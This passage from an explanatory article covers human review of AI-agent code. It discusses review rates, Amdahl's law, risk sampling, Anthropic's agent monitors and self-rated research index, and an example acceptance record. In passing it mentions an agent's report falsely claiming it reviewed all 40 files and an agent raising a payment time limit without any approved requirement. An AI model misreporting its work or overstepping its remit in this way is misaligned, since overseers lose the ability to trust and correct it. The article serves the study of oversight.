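He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate stayed nearly flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. As the researchers explain, these are weak signs. A merge is little evidence of quality once review has become lenient or automatic, and the share of reversals can fall simply because the total number of pull requests grows. Neither figure counts undetected faults or code that has become harder to maintain.

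This evidence is more recent than METR's. Changes that the company labelled as written by AI were merged about as often as other changes by the same developer. This result isn't comparable to METR's because the company's developers could revise a change before it was merged. The evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

Public projects show a similar pattern where people run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories of organisations that develop AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024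 to below 30%.

Anthropic has run into the same limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint there, which the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law. This law says that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts dominate. If writing a change takes 60% of the time and reviewing it 40%, writing ten times faster makes the whole job only

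1 ÷ (0.6 ÷ 10 + 0.4) ≈ 2.2

times as fast. Even instant writing would give a factor of only 2.5. The quickest way to go faster is then to review less, and a team may do that without ever deciding to.

### Where to spend reviewers' time

Reading every line has the best chance of finding a fault that nobody thought to rule out in the specification. That is how a reviewer discovered that the key–value store kept seeds instead of its clients' data. Reading also teaches other people how the code works. But when changes arrive faster than people can read them, a rule that people must read every line isn't followed in practice. A quick approval without a comment counts as a human review in the project's records, even if the reviewer hardly looked at the code.

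A person can instead read the specification and the evidence that the program meets it. This takes less time if, as Sion and April argue, requirements grow more slowly than code, and the shop's owner can do it without knowing how to program. But it can't reveal a fault that the specification permits, and it would miss most of the poor code that METR's maintainers objected to. Somebody also has to know how the evidence was produced, because a table of passing tests looks the same whoever wrote the tests.

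Sampling by risk means reading the changes where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those that affect payments, personal data or permissions. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer review. Sampling by risk can miss a harmful change if the risk is misjudged. The agent that raised the shop's payment time limit from 5 to 60 seconds did so in a settings file, where few people would expect trouble. The builder shouldn't classify the risk of its own changes. A program can do that from the list of changed files.

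Anthropic's oversight of its own agents shows how small such samples can be. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one automatic monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. These numbers measure only what the monitors caught, so someone would have to examine transcripts that no monitor had flagged to estimate what was missed.

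For the same reason, a team that samples by risk should also read a few of the supposedly safe changes, chosen at random. If 10% of those changes were faulty, a random sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of containing no faulty ones. A clean sample is good evidence that the rate is below 10%, provided that the reviewers can recognise faults. It is poor evidence against much lower rates, because 74% of such samples would be clean if 1% of the changes were faulty.

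He and colleagues leave open how best to divide people's attention. For the shop, a combination seems sensible:

| Change | What a person reads |
|---|---|
| Payments, personal data, permissions, tests or the specification | Every changed line, and the evidence |
| Other changes to what the software does | The requirement and the evidence for it |
| Wording and formatting | A random sample |

If the reviewers can't keep up even with the top row, the agents should propose fewer changes.

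### When a laboratory rates its own work

The same questions apply to claims about AI development as a whole. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used Claude itself to make this measurement.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks. A separate Claude model then assigned each a level from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy.

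Claude "leads" a task (level AL4) if it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt under a person's supervision. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

Using a separate model for the ratings gives some independence, much as a fresh session does for a verifier. But two Claude models may share a tendency to overrate or underrate Claude's part in a task, and the company controls both. And if agents wrote some of the records, the ratings rest partly on agents' accounts of their own work.

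A steady bias of this kind would distort the 26% figure more than the trend. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by bias alone if the same method produced both figures. Anthropic could check the 26% figure by having people rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and by having another company's model rate the same sample.

Even an accurate rating would not measure the quality or speed of the research. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment carried out nearly all of their projects from a high-level prompt, and the experts rejected both papers. The amount of code is no better a measure. Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates from this that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The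 estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it. Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Outsiders have contributed mainly to the index's design. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, but Anthropic's models made the ratings. Epoch AI has also published what it calls a first attempt at listing the tasks involved in AI research.

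METR (2026) reviewed an earlier self-assessment by Anthropic, the February 2026 risk report, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey, among other things, and argued that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it. The review came out months before the index, so it doesn't confirm or refute the 26%, but it shows that an outside reader can find problems that the company's own process let through.

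METR may have done a closer check since. The website Globaia reports that METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews, and found about twice the pace of progress. This account is second-hand, and the pace of progress is not the same as the share of work that Claude leads. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Those evaluators would be well placed to repeat the ratings on a sample. Until somebody does, the 26% is a disclosed estimate that no outsider is known to have verified.

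### A record of the decision

A team can write down the result of its checks on a single page, with separate lists of what it verified, what it found violated and what it could not verify. For the decision itself, the shop could use these rules:

- Reject the change if somebody has reproduced a violation of an approved requirement.
- Look further if a check failed and nobody knows why, or if an important requirement lacks evidence that the team could get at a reasonable cost.
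- Accept the change if every mandatory requirement has current evidence, or if a named person with the authority to do so has accepted the gap.

The last rule lets work continue when a complete check isn't possible. For example, the owner could accept that nobody has tested simultaneous retries on two servers, as long as the shop runs only one server. The record should state that condition, because a later agent might otherwise add a second server.

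The example record below is for the payment change whose report claimed that the agent had reviewed all 40 files. The three tests that had no connection have since passed. The owner has answered the contract's open questions and decided that the shop must refuse a retry with a different amount, which became guarantee G5. The developer, not the builder, fills in the record.

```
ACCEPTANCE RECORD

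Change          Commit 8d20f4b, repairs to the payment code
Specification   REQ-23 at commit 7c41e9a, approved by the owner
Builder         Codex, session 131
Verifier        Fresh session, wrote its first tests before seeing the code
Human review    The developer read every changed line

Three claims have been verified against the provider's records. The first (G1) is that a payment and all its retries create exactly one transaction. After a lost reply and three retries, the records showed one transaction. The second (G2) is that a retry after a new login is still a retry. Three retries, each after a new login, produced one transaction. The third (G3) is that two customers who send the same key make separate payments. Two accounts using one key produced two transactions. All 412 existing tests also pass on a clean copy of the commit.

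The shop violated G5, under which it must refuse a retry with a different amount. After a first request for 5.00, the shop reported success for a retry of 8.00 but had charged only 5.00. The developer reproduced this twice.

G4, that G1 also holds for retries that reach two servers at once, has not been verified because the test environment has only one server. The increase in the payment time limit from 5 to 60 seconds has not been verified either. No approved requirement covers it, so the owner has to decide.

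Decision        Rejected because of G5
Decided by      The owner, 7 October 2026
Next steps      Repair G5. Settle the time limit. Test G4 on two servers.
                Start a new record for the new commit.
```
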